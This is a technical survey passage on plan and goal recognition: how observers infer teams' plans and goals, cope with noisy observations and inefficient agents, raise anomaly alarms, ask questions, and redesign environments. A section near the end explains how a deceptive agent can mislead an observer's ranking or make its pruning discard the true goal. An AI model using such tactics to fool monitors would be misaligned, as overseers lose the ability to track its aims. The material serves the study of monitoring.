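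Before monitoring begins, the method builds two lookup tables from the library. One records which behaviours can follow each other within a plan. The other pairs the behaviour a team can show just before a split with the behaviour a new sub-team can show just after it. Suppose that in one plan six agents advance, then two break off to attack. If the observer sees two agents leave an advancing team and start to attack, it looks up "advance, attack" in the second table and considers only the sub-plans listed there.

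In simulations with 100 agents and a library of 20 plans, recognition took an average of 0.14 seconds. With both tables, the computation stayed almost constant as the library grew, while checking every plan took time roughly proportional to the library's size.

If the observer misidentifies a behaviour, however, the tables may rule out the true plan. Sukthankar and Sycara therefore suggest using them to rank plans when observations are noisy, giving each plan credit for every observed change that it allows. They tested this on a library of 100 plans, replacing up to half of the observations with random ones. Even with half replaced, the true plan ranked about fifth on average.

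They propose examining only the top 10% of plans in detail. With half the observations replaced, the true plan's rank averaged about 5, with a standard deviation of 12.4. A spread that large is possible only if the true plan sometimes ranked below tenth, so this cut-off would sometimes have discarded it.

The method also requires knowing which agents are on the same team at each moment. Sukthankar and Sycara suggest inferring this from the agents' positions if the teams are far apart, or assuming that agents behaving in the same way belong to the same team. The second assumption can fail in the helicopter example, since a scout and its attackers may behave differently under the same plan.

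### Using a planner, and allowing for bad observations

Argenta and Doyle's *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* (2016) extends Ramírez and Geffner's strict cost test to teams. The observer tests every combination of a candidate goal and a possible team, and rejects a combination if requiring the plan to include the team's observed actions raises its minimum cost.

Five agents can form 31 different teams, so one version of the program starts with 31 candidate teams for every goal. A faster version starts with one team of all five agents for each goal, and removes an agent from a team when that agent's action raises the cost. With 64 goals and nine observed actions, the first version might need up to 64 × 10 × 31 = 19,840 plans, while the second needs at most 64 × 10 + 64 × 4 = 896.

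Argenta and Doyle generated 5,180 problems in which one or two teams of robot arms stacked blocks. The faster version computed an average of 1.05 plans per goal at each time step, compared with 0.56 for single-agent problems, so searching over teams roughly doubled the planning work rather than multiplying it by the number of possible teams.

The speed depends on assuming that agents act optimally, that teams don't get in each other's way, and that adding a member never makes a goal harder to reach. The faster version also never puts a removed agent back, so one wasted movement can permanently exclude an agent from its true team. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2017) describes a successor that ranks the possible teams and goals by probability.

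Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith, in *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, point out that earlier work mostly assumed a perfect record of every agent's actions. In practice, some observations are missing, and others are wrong or do not fit any plan. An observer may also see only a change in the world, such as an open door, and not who caused it. Shvo and colleagues build the observations into a planning problem, so that a standard planner can search for plans that account for them.

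*Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (Sohrabi et al., 2016) shows how a planner can tolerate errors when observing a single agent, by adding a penalty to a plan's cost for each missing observation and each observation that the plan treats as noise. The size of the penalties determines how readily the observer disregards observations that don't fit a plan. Suppose one plan costs 10 but leaves an observation unexplained, and another costs 14 and explains everything. With a penalty of 3, the first plan costs 13 and is better. With a penalty of 5, it costs 15 and the second plan is better.

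Sohrabi and colleagues then estimate each plan's probability from its total cost. Listing every plan would be impractical, so they divide the probability among a sample of plans the planner has found. If the true plan is not in the sample, it receives no probability, even when it fits the observations perfectly.

### Learning how teams behave

*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, June 2026) replaced both the library and the planner with a neural network. Its method, MAGR-BB, infers each team's goal rather than its detailed plan. The network learns by trial and error to control agents in teams. Given the current situation, an agent, its teammates and their goal, it outputs a probability for each action the agent could take next. These probabilities also depend on what some of the teammates are doing in the same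 time step.

To test a hypothesis, the observer gives the network a supposed team and goal, and looks up the probability of the action each agent actually took. The score of a team and goal is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

S(team, goal) = Σ log P(observed action | situation, team, goal)

The sum covers every member and every time step so far. The method treats any probability below 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰, so an apparently impossible action lowers a hypothesis's score by about 23 points without eliminating it. If the agents finish and a team has not reached its supposed goal, the method subtracts another 2 points.

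A team's score must not depend on the goals of other teams. The score of a complete hypothesis is then simply the sum of its teams' scores, which lets the observer discard many hypotheses at once by *branch and bound*. Suppose the observer wants only the best hypothesis, and compares two ways of dividing four agents into pairs:

| Division | Best score for one pair | Best score for the other pair | Best possible total |
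|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| AC and BD | −9 | −6 | −15 |

No choice of goals for AC and BD can score higher than −15, so the observer can reject that division without examining its combinations of goals. Further observations can only lower a score, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so −15 is still an upper bound at the next time step. If the best hypothesis for AB and CD then scores −9, the observer doesn't need to update the scores for AC and BD.

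Thomas and colleagues prove that this shortcut never discards a hypothesis that belongs in the top *k*. Apart from ties, it produces the same ranking as scoring every complete hypothesis. The guarantee covers only the search, so if the network models the agents' behavior poorly, both methods will give the same wrong answer.

The test used one domain, a version of Blocks World with two teams of two agents. Each team had a separate workspace with seven blocks, and its goal was to stack two, three or four of them in a particular order. This gives 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible goals per team. There are three ways to divide four agents into pairs and two ways to assign the pairs to the workspaces, so there are 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 hypotheses.

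Thomas and colleagues tested five runs at each of four noise levels. At the highest level, each time step had a 20% chance of having its actions replaced by random ones. The method identified the correct teams and goals by the end of every run:

| | Noise up to 10% | Noise of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of run, in steps | 7.0–7.4 | 8.4 |
| Steps until the teams were correct | 1.6 | 1.6 |
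| Steps until teams and goals were correct | 6.4–6.8 | 7.2 |
| Complete hypotheses built at the last step | 10 | 10 |
| Speed compared with exhaustive search | 2.91 times | 2.43 times |

Building 10 hypotheses instead of more than seven million made the program only two to three times as fast because most of the remaining work was not in building hypotheses. The exhaustive version also reused the scores of individual teams, so it needed only 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 team scores at each step. Branch and bound removed about half of this scoring at low noise and 39% at the highest noise level.

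The method found the teams quickly, but the test made this fairly easy. Each team had its own blocks, so the blocks an agent handled largely revealed its team. The observer also saw every action and the complete state of both workspaces. Identifying the goals took almost the whole run, which would leave a monitor little time to intervene. Thomas and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept and suggest trying shared resources, incomplete observations and larger teams.

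The true division and goals must also be among the candidates. Four agents can be divided into teams in 15 ways, but the test included only the three divisions into pairs. If three agents had worked together while the fourth worked alone, or if a team had been building a stack of five blocks, none of the 7,154,784 hypotheses would have been correct, but the method would still have returned its ten best.

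## When the true plan is missing from the set

If the true plan is missing from the observer's set of hypotheses, the set is either empty or made up only of wrong plans. An empty set is a sign of an error in the library, the model of behaviour or the observations, but a set of wrong plans looks the same to the observer as one that contains the true plan.

If the true plan is missing from the library, the set of matching plans will be empty only if no other plan covers the observed behaviour. The four helicopter plans cover everything the observer can see, so in the earlier example a pilot searching for a missing teammate still produced the set {F, J}. If the observer could also see the helicopter's position, and the library recorded where each plan should take it, the pilot's behaviour might match none of the plans.

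### Treating an empty set as an alarm

Avrahami-Zilberbrand used empty sets to detect unusual behaviour. The library contains only normal behaviour, and the system raises an alarm whenever SBR finds no matching hypothesis. This suits public places, where there are many recordings of ordinary behaviour and few of the behaviour the system should catch.

The main tests used paths from CAVIAR, a research collection of surveillance video. A learning program divided the floor into squares 55 cm wide and stored each normal path as a sequence of squares. People rarely walk in the same place twice, so each square had an adjustable margin that overlapped its neighbours. Avrahami-Zilberbrand built the library from 100 copies of one path, with simulated tracking errors, and tested whether the system could distinguish that path from another that curved away near the end.

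With a narrow margin, the system flagged many normal walkers. With margins from 11 to 15 on the scale used, it flagged every unusual path and no normal ones. With wider margins, it began to miss unusual paths. But below a margin of about 12, the average alarm came before the walker had left the normal path, so some alarms that seemed correct were caused by tracking errors. At 16, only 1% of alarms came too early and 1% too late.

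The system also caught people who walked the normal path and then turned back, because they crossed the squares in the wrong order. With a margin of 15, it flagged all of them within about 2.5 seconds of the turn. Another test added a limit on how long a person could stand still. A normal stop lasted 7.8 seconds. When the system allowed between 0.6 and 6 extra seconds, it caught every overlong stop without false alarms, but it missed them with larger allowances.

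Avrahami-Zilberbrand also used 164 normal paths recorded by a commercial tracker. In each round, the system learned from about nine-tenths of the paths and was tested on the rest. It wrongly flagged four of the 164, or about 2.4%. At that rate, a building with 10,000 visitors a day would have about 240 false alarms daily. The commercial data included only two unusual paths, a turn and a long stop. The system caught both, but two cases are too few to reliably estimate how often it would miss unusual behaviour in practice.

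An empty set can have an innocent cause. In one of Avrahami-Zilberbrand's examples, two friends are waiting in a security line. One leaves for the toilet and rejoins the other in the middle of the line. Her position fits a step in the library, but SBR's order check fails because she did not come from the back. Avrahami-Zilberbrand proposed keeping a history of which people had been behaving as a group. The system would then clear anyone who fails only the order check and is doing the same as the rest of the group. The thesis illustrates this idea but does not test it.

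Wider margins, longer time limits and steps that the observer may skip help protect completeness for known plans by keeping the true plan in the set. They also make behaviour from an unknown plan more likely to fit something in the library, so unknown plans become harder to notice. Some dangerous behaviour, such as putting down a suitcase, belongs in any library of normal behaviour, so it never produces an empty set.

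### Rejecting every candidate

A probabilistic recogniser rarely has an empty set, but it can raise an alarm if the observations are very unlikely under every hypothesis. It has to check this before scaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the observations have a probability of 0.001 under one plan and 0.0001 under the other, and the plans have equal priors. After scaling, the first plan has a probability of 0.91, which looks confident even though neither plan explains the behaviour well. The alarm threshold must also allow for the number of observations, because any particular long sequence is improbable, even under the true plan.

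In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) model an observer that knows only a sample of the courses of action open to an agent, and they use the model to guide a planner's search. The probability that a partial course of action is aimed at the goal is the share of its known continuations that reach the goal, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one. If four equally likely continuations are known and three reach the goal, the probability is 0.75. If no continuations are known, the formula gives 0/0, and Rosa and colleagues set the probability to zero.

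This convention works for a planner, which needs to find only one plan. A monitoring agent that followed it would mistake its ignorance of a plan for evidence against that plan, so a pilot who took an unfamiliar route to the way-point would appear not to be going there.

A planner could generate the unfamiliar route, but not a goal missing from the observer's list. In *What's the Context?*, their 2021 survey of the assumptions behind planner-based goal recognition, Masters and Vered suggested future work on goals that the observer must infer without a known list.

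### False and missing observations

A faulty observation can make the right plan appear not to fit, even when that plan is in the library. Masters and Vered point out that researchers use "noise" both for observations of things that never happened and for inefficient actions that did happen. They recommend using the word only for false observations, because a method that handles one problem may not handle the other.

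Sohrabi and colleagues build their penalties for faulty observations into the planning problem by adding two artificial actions for each observation. An "explain" action is free, but the planner can use it only when the observed fact is true at that point in the plan. A "discard" action lets the planner ignore the observation at a cost. The planner must explain or discard every observation, in order, before it can finish. The total cost of a plan is

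V = cost of the actions + b₁ × missing observations + b₂ × discarded observations.

In their experiments, b₁ was 2 and b₂ was 4. Take the earlier recipes for tea (boil water, add a tea bag, pour) and soup (boil water, chop an onion, add stock, simmer), and let each action cost 1. The observer reports boiling, chopping and pouring. No single recipe contains all three, so a strict recogniser that allowed only these steps would reject both. With penalties, both survive:

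| Plan | Actions | Missing | Discarded | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 3 | 1 × 2 | 1 × 4 | 9 |
| Soup | 4 | 2 × 2 | 1 × 4 | 12 |

The formula treats stock and simmering as missed observations, although the cook may not have reached those steps yet. It therefore penalizes long plans in their early stages, a drawback for a monitor that has to follow events as they happen.

A planner can discard every observation if necessary, so any goal that the agent could reach remains possible. Completeness then depends on which plans the observer samples and which goals it drops as unlikely. Sohrabi and colleagues give each sampled plan a probability proportional to 1 − V/ΣV, where the sum covers the whole sample. For tea and soup alone, the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43. But in a sample of 50 plans with an average V of 15, a plan with a V of 10 would be only about 1% more probable than one with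 a V of 20. The formula includes a constant that can increase such differences. Without it, a goal's probability in a large sample depends mostly on how many sampled plans reach that goal.

The experiments added two false observations to sequences that averaged about 16. They compared Ramírez and Geffner's cost method with two versions of the new one, which sampled either the 1,000 cheapest plans or 50 plans that differed substantially from one another. The table covers the cost method and the version with 50 varied plans. A method "kept" a goal if it ranked the goal first or gave it a probability above 5%. The ranges cover tests with 25% to 100% of the true observations:

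| Domain | Candidate goals | True goal kept, cost method | True goal kept, varied plans | Goals kept, varied plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3 | 0–14% | 57–86% | 1.0–1.3 |
| Grid | 5 | 0–10% | 81–86% | 3.2–3.6 |
| Intrusion | 20 | 25–38% | 58–77% | 4.5–5.5 |
| Campus | 2 | 100% | 86–98% | 1.8–1.9 |

Tolerance helped greatly in three of the four domains. In the kitchen, the tolerant method kept little more than one goal on average. In the grid, it had to keep most of the goals. Even without false observations, it kept 2.6 to 3.2 of the five, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 for the cost method. On the campus problems, it kept nearly every goal and still lost the true one more often.

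Across all domains, the version with varied plans kept the true goal in 79% of the problems with false observations, compared with 46% for the version with the lowest-cost plans and 35% for the cost method. The version with the lowest-cost plans often ran out of time before finding them.

*Robust Neurosymbolic Goal and Plan Recognition* instead combines machine learning with a planner, using earlier data to make up for faulty observations. On problems with both false and missing observations, the combination did better than methods that used only machine learning or only a planner.

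### Agents that do not act as the model expects

Accurate observations can also mislead a recogniser that overestimates the agent's efficiency. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) found that the leading cost-based systems give counter-intuitive results even when an agent is only slightly inefficient. A later version of the work, *Expecting the unexpected*, adds that the problem may become noticeable only when the agent is very inefficient.

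Ramírez and Geffner's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the observed actions add nothing to the cost of reaching goal A and 2 to the cost of reaching goal B. With β = 1 and equal priors, A has a probability of 0.81. If the agent instead wanders so badly that its actions add 10 to the cost of A and 12 to the cost of B, the probability of A rises to 0.88, even though the behaviour fits both goals worse.

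Masters and Sardina proposed a measure of how inefficient the agent is likely to be, and a probability formula whose confidence falls as the expected inefficiency rises. Lower confidence is useful to a monitor because it gives less reason to discard goals that currently rank low.

People seem able to recognise the goal of inefficient behaviour. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* reports that in experiments by Berkovitz in 2018, people in many cases quickly and correctly recognised the goal of a motion that was far from optimal. They took longer with optimal motions.

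Efficient agents can also follow different plans, since a goal often has several equally good ones. Most test sets contain only the plans that a particular planner produced. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* tested a landmark recogniser on five different plans for each goal. In an example with four possible stacks of blocks, the recogniser saw half the actions of each of five plans for the same stack and identified the stack for only one of them.

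The full results use a score for the share of the recogniser's chosen goals that were correct, and count a goal as recognised only if the recogniser got it right for enough of the five plans:

| Actions seen | Score if one correct plan in five is enough | Score if all five must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 13 |
| 30% | 78 | 35 |
| 50% | 90 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 93 |

The paper's comparison starts from a still higher score of 81 with 10% of the actions observed. That score uses a threshold of zero, which counts a goal as recognised even if the recogniser missed it all five times.

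The study attributes the decline to planner bias, but the test also removed actions at random from each plan, so the five versions differed both in the plan and in which of its actions the recogniser received. When the recogniser received every action, only the plans differed, and the score hardly fell. Much of the decline when it received fewer actions may therefore come from the missing actions. Either way, a recogniser that succeeds on one partial record of an agent's behaviour may well fail on another for the same goal.

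An observer can also learn how a particular agent tends to behave. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of a person who has two equally quick routes to a grocery shop in the north-east and always takes the one through a park to the north. The person's workplace is to the south-east. If the person sets off due east, a recogniser that assumes only that people take efficient routes assigns both destinations the same probability. An observer that knows the habit infers that the person is going to work.

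GRAIL trains a separate neural network for each candidate goal to imitate recorded journeys to that goal. It then compares the agent's actions with those each network would take, and chooses the goal whose network matches most closely. One version copies the recorded actions directly. An adversarial version trains each goal's network against a second network that learns to distinguish imitated behaviour from the recordings.

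In a simulated grid with two goals and an agent with a habit like the walker's, all the versions of GRAIL achieved a perfect F₁ score, which combines false identifications and misses on a scale from 0 to 1. GRAQL, an earlier method that learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error, scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Elhadad and colleagues also tested an inefficient agent, which made pointless turns before each action, and an optimal one:

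| Agent | Goals | Journey seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, direct copying | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Inefficient | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Inefficient | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Inefficient | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Optimal | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Optimal | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
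| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

GRAIL's advantage was largest with six goals and an inefficient agent. With two goals, GRAQL was often as good or better. The smaller differences mean little, because each goal had only three test journeys and the scores varied widely between runs. On a simulated robot arm with noisy movements, GRAIL's score was up to about 0.4 higher than another earlier method's.

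GRAIL learned from recordings that showed the same habits and inefficiencies as the test journeys, and GRAQL did not have these recordings. The results therefore show how much a recogniser gains from knowing the agent's habits when those habits stay the same. An agent that acquired a new habit could mislead GRAIL much as the walker misleads a recogniser that assumes efficiency. GRAIL also chooses from a fixed list of goals. Elhadad and colleagues write that handling goals outside the list would require further tools, such as methods for detecting novelty or discovering new goals.

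### Agents that mislead the observer

A deceptive agent deliberately departs from the expected behaviour. Sardina, in *Goal-Intention Recognition*, describes deception as the dual of goal recognition. The task in deception is to generate behaviour that is as deceptive as possible but still achieves the agent's objective. In path planning, the deceiver has a start, a true goal and one or more decoys. It looks for a route to the true goal, within a length limit, that keeps the observer from ranking that goal first for as long as possible.

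The deceiver can often succeed without removing its true goal from the observer's set. Take the earlier grid, with M four rows straight up and L and R two columns to either side of it. The agent's true goal is R. It walks straight up to M and then turns right. With Ramírez and Geffner's formula, β = 1 and equal priors, the probabilities are:

| Position | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any of the first four steps | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
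| After the fifth step, to the right | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

R never leaves the set, so the observer's monitoring is complete throughout. But the ranking is wrong for four of the six steps. The deception adds no steps to the agent's route, which is one of the shortest to R.

An agent willing to walk further can mislead the observer more. Suppose it goes two columns left and four rows up to L before crossing to R, which takes ten steps instead of six. By the time it reaches L, the probability of R has fallen to 0.03. An observer that drops goals below 0.05 then loses the true goal, so the deception and the observer's pruning together make the set incomplete. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier strict test would have dropped R at the first step to the left, because no shortest route to R begins that way.

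A recogniser that matches behaviour against a library is vulnerable in a different way. If a pilot following F lands to look as if they are waiting, F drops out of RESL's set without any ranking or pruning, just as it would if engine trouble had forced the landing.

A deceiver cannot mislead an observer about its destination indefinitely. Masters and Sardiña (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, show that each goal is surrounded by an area where their method is guaranteed to rank that goal first. The observer can calculate the area's radius in advance from the costs of travelling between the start and the goals. An agent must enter this area to reach its goal, but by then the observer may have little time to respond.

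Such deception usually assumes a naive observer, one that believes the agent is unaware of being watched. In 2021, Masters and Vered knew of no deceptive method based on this kind of goal recognition that assumed a more suspicious observer. Ang, Chan and colleagues instead treat recognition as a game in which the agent acts strategically (*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*).

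An observer that suspects deception may do better to keep low-ranked goals than to trust the ranking. If a team monitor compares sets of matching hypotheses without ranking them, a deceiver that affects only the ranking cannot cause a false alarm. But the deceiver can still hide a disagreement by acting in a way that fits both its own plan and its teammates' plan.

### Which assumptions researchers state

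Masters and Vered identified 20 common assumptions in planner-based goal recognition. They compared 29 papers or groups of papers, marking which complications each one allowed for and whether it stated its position explicitly. Counting the marks for the complications most relevant to completeness gives:

| Complication | Position stated | Allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing observations | 21 | 23 |
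| Inefficient agents | 17 | 24 |
| False observations | 11 | 5 |
| Agent and observer have different models | 8 | 9 |
| Agent aware of the observer | 7 | 11 |
| Goals that change | 3 | 2 |

Most authors therefore say whether observations may be missing, and more than half say whether the agent may be inefficient. Few say whether the agent might change its goal or know that somebody is watching. When a paper doesn't state an assumption, Masters and Vered infer it from the paper's definitions and experiments, and it is usually the simplest one. Someone choosing a recogniser for a monitor would have to infer unstated assumptions in the same way.

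The comparison has no column for whether the true goal must be on the list of candidates. Some recent papers state this assumption. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, for example, requires in its formal definition that the true goal belong to the candidate set. It also says that the agent is unaware of the observer and unaffected by it.

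## Narrowing the set by asking, moving or redesigning the task

An observer can often narrow a set of hypotheses by watching for longer, but this may take too long or not help. For example, an attack helicopter looks the same under W (wait at the point) and H (ordered halt) while it stays on the ground. The observer can instead ask the agent about its plan or move to where it can see more. Someone who controls the environment or the agent's choice of plans can also make different plans look different sooner.

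### Choosing what to ask

*Sequential Plan Recognition* studies an observer that asks the agent a series of yes-or-no questions. Its main example is VirtualLabs, a program in which students carry out simulated chemistry experiments. After seven actions, PHATT had an average of 11,759 hypotheses. Students would take a long time to describe a whole plan and might make mistakes. If the observer asked whether one complete hypothesis was correct, the answer would usually be "no", which would reveal very little. The observer therefore asks about a single plan, which may be part of many hypotheses.

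The plans in the hypotheses are often unfinished, which affects what an answer rules out. The paper illustrates this with four abstract plan trees, and a kitchen example can have the same structure. Suppose an observer has seen a cook fill a pot with water and has four hypotheses:

- H1: spaghetti, with the sauce undecided
- H2: a pasta dish, with the pasta and sauce undecided
- H3: pasta with marinara sauce, with the kind of pasta undecided
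- H4: soup

The observer asks whether the cook is making spaghetti. A "yes" removes only H4. H3 stays, even though it doesn't specify spaghetti, because the dish may be spaghetti marinara. In general, a "yes" removes a hypothesis only if none of its plans could be completed in a way that fits the plan in the question.

A "no" removes only H1, because H2 and H3 could still become dishes with other kinds of pasta. In general, a "no" removes every hypothesis that contains the plan in the question or a more detailed version of it. If the observer had asked about pasta instead of spaghetti, a "no" would have removed all three hypotheses.

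To choose a question, the observer calculates how much uncertainty each one would leave on average. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 for a single hypothesis and 2 for four equally likely ones. For a question about plan *t*, the expected entropy is

P(t) × entropy after "yes" + (1 − P(t)) × entropy after "no",

where P(t) is the total probability of the hypotheses that contain *t* or a more detailed version of it. The observer asks the question with the lowest result. If the four hypotheses are equally likely, the calculation is:

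| Question | P(t) | Left after "yes" | Left after "no" | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti? | 0.25 | H1, H2, H3 | H2, H3, H4 | 1.58 |
| Pasta? | 0.75 | H1, H2, H3 | H4 | 1.19 |

The observer therefore asks about pasta. The formula probably understates the chance of a "yes" to spaghetti, since H2 and H3 could also turn into spaghetti dishes. This makes no difference, because either answer about spaghetti leaves three equally likely hypotheses.

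The researchers tested the rule on 100 simulated problems and on 35 logs of students using VirtualLabs. The table gives the average number of questions the observer needed after seven actions to narrow the set as far as it could:

| How the observer chose its questions | Simulated problems | VirtualLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected entropy | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| Most probable plan | 21.0 | 18.9 |
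| Most probable hypothesis | 19.9 | 21.6 |
| At random | 28.7 | 27.8 |

The entropy rule needed about a third fewer questions than random choice. In VirtualLabs, it was only slightly better than asking about the most probable plan. The questions usually reduced the VirtualLabs set to a single hypothesis, which would have taken 13 or 14 questions even if each one had halved the set. In the simulated problems, about 30% of the hypotheses remained with every method, because no further question could separate them.

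Few students would tolerate 18 questions after seven actions, so the early questions matter most in practice. The entropy rule's lead over the other methods was statistically significant for the first five questions. The study used existing logs in which experts had labelled the correct hypothesis, so it did not measure how students would react to the interruptions.

The researchers prove that the questions never remove the correct hypothesis, as long as the original set contains it and the agent answers truthfully. If the cook is making risotto, all four hypotheses are wrong. A truthful "no" to the question about pasta then leaves only soup, and the observer is more certain of a wrong answer than before.

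### When to interrupt

Asking has drawbacks even when the answers are truthful. People may reply slowly or start to ignore questions if asked too often, and an enemy may exploit messages between agents. *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints* (Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2014) therefore extends SBR with a rule for deciding whether to ask or wait.

The rule uses records of earlier episodes to estimate how long recognition will take. In their soccer example, a player stood at the same spot at time steps 34, 35 and 36, and SBR narrowed the set to one plan at step 50. The waits from those three time steps were 16, 15 and 14 steps, an average of 15. The average from eight earlier episodes at that spot was 12.92 steps, so the new estimate was (8 × 12.92 + 15) / 9 = 13.15.

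The observer also counts how often each plan turned out to be correct in similar circumstances. If it has confirmed one plan 20 times and the only alternative 5 times, it gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. It then compares the expected wait with the deadline for a useful response, and the highest probability with a chosen threshold:

| | Some plan reaches the threshold | No plan reaches it |
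|---|---|---|
| Recognition expected in time | Wait | Waiting is possible but risky |
| Recognition expected too late | Act on the most likely plan | Ask |

Suppose the observer expects to wait 21 steps but has to respond within 15, and its best hypothesis has a probability of 0.8. It acts on that hypothesis if its threshold is 0.75, but asks if the threshold is 0.9. The top right cell is risky because the estimated wait may be wrong, and the deadline could then arrive before the observer has a plan it trusts enough to act on.

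Fagundes and colleagues checked only that the estimates stabilized in a simulation. One estimate fluctuated for six episodes and then stayed near 21 steps. They did not test whether the rule led to better-timed interruptions, and the rule does not separately account for the time the agent takes to answer. The records can also be misleading if the library is incomplete, because the observer updates its counts as if the last remaining hypothesis were correct.

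### Moving to get a better view

In *active goal recognition*, the observer chooses its actions partly for what they will reveal about the other agent's goal. Shvo and McIlraith's *Active Goal Recognition* (2020) gives an early formal account in which the observer acts to gather evidence and uses landmarks to eliminate candidate goals. Amato and Baisero's paper of the same title (2019) considers an observer that also has its own task, so observing takes time away from that task.

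The observer in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* has no task other than recognizing the agent's goal. In the paper's introductory example, an agent is heading for one of two goals, and the observer can place a single motion detector. A detector on a stretch shared by both routes will probably go off, but this reveals almost nothing about which goal the agent has. A detector on only one of the routes is informative even if it doesn't go off, because that is evidence for the other goal.

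Suppose an agent is equally likely to have either of two goals. It passes the detector with probability 0.8 if it is heading for the first goal and 0.1 if it is heading for the second. If the detector goes off, the probability of the first goal rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 0.18.

The observer keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's position *s* and goal *g*. At each time step, it first works out where the agent could have moved under each goal, and then corrects the result using what it saw from its own position *u*:

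new P(s, g) ∝ P(observation | s, u) × Σ P(s | s′, g) × old P(s′, g)

The sum runs over the agent's possible previous positions s′. If the observer looks at an area and sees nobody, positions in that area become less likely, and so do the goals that would have taken the agent there.

The observer chooses the action that maximises the sum of the squared probabilities of the goals. This sum is its expected confidence in the true goal according to its own beliefs. It uses this expectation because it doesn't know which goal is true, so it can't maximise its confidence in that goal directly. With two equally likely goals, the sum is 0.5. In the worked case, the detector on one route raises it to 0.75 on average, while a detector that both kinds of agent are equally likely to pass leaves it at 0.5.

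Calculating the best sequence of actions exactly would take too long, so the observer uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. This method simulates possible sequences of moves and observations, and simulates the moves that have done well so far more often. The observer runs 100 simulations before each move.

The tests used grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells with three candidate goals. The observer could see at most a 5 × 5 area in front of it. The agent avoided some cells for reasons hidden from the observer, so its route could look inefficient. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the observer gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the time the agent arrived:

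| Grid and starting distance | Random movement | Search and follow | Greedy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 cells | 24 | 66 | 82 | 82 |
| Small, 5 cells | 12 | 46 | 76 | 70 |
| Small, 7 cells | 18 | 34 | 68 | 66 |
| Large, 3 cells | 28 | 54 | 80 | 86 |
| Large, 5 cells | 16 | 24 | 70 | 60 |
| Large, 10 cells | 12 | 16 | 60 | 30 |

The first two observers used a passive recognition method that did not treat failing to see the agent as evidence. The other two used the combined probabilities. The greedy observer moved towards the agent's most likely position and did at least as well as tree search in five of the six settings. On the large grid, tree search looked only about four steps ahead, often too few to include a sighting of the agent. Its advantage is that it needs no rule of thumb specific to grids.

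The observers differed in how they moved and how they interpreted what they saw, so the table does not separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of interpretation, the researchers also applied both interpretation methods to the same sequences of observations. The combined probabilities did better in every setting, so part of the gain came from using the times when the observer saw nobody.

This observer was unusually free because it could pass through obstacles that stopped the agent, and the agent ignored it. A scout pilot, by contrast, would have to interrupt its search for the enemy to turn back and check on the attackers. The true goal must also be among the candidates, or the observer will move to become more certain of a wrong one.

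### Changing the environment

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, asked how to arrange an environment so that any agent reveals its goal early. They measure an environment by its *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd), the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. They assume that agents always take an optimal route and that the observer sees every step, so the wcd is the length of the longest initial sequence of steps shared by optimal routes to two different goals.

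Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates. On the earlier grid, the gates L and R can be placed four rows up and two columns to either side of the start. Every shortest route then takes four steps up and two to the side, left for L and right for R, in any order. Routes to different gates can share only the upward steps. A passenger can walk all four, the length of the hall, before turning, so the wcd is 4.

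A single barrier directly above the entrance reduces the wcd to 0 because passengers have to turn left or right at once. Both gates are still six steps away. Keren, Gal and Karpas allow only changes that keep the shortest route to every goal the same length. If M, four steps straight up from the entrance, were also a possible goal, they would reject this barrier because it would lengthen the shortest route to M to six steps. Blocking every later turn out of the middle column would also reduce the wcd to 0, but it would take eight barriers.

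A planner can calculate the wcd by planning for two imaginary agents that start together and head for different goals, with a small discount for each step they take together. In the airport example, the two routes have a total cost of 12. With a discount of 0.1 per shared step, staying together for four steps reduces this to 11.6. The discount makes the agents separate as late as possible, but it must be too small to make a detour worthwhile, so that they stay on optimal routes. With more than two goals, the wcd is the largest result across all pairs.

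In tests on four sets of planning problems, the better search method found a way to reduce the wcd in 9% to 47% of cases, depending on the set. Some searches ran out of time. In others, no reduction may have been possible, because removing an action helps only if the agent has another route that is just as good. In one problem, blocking a single move was enough to cut the wcd from 4 to 0.

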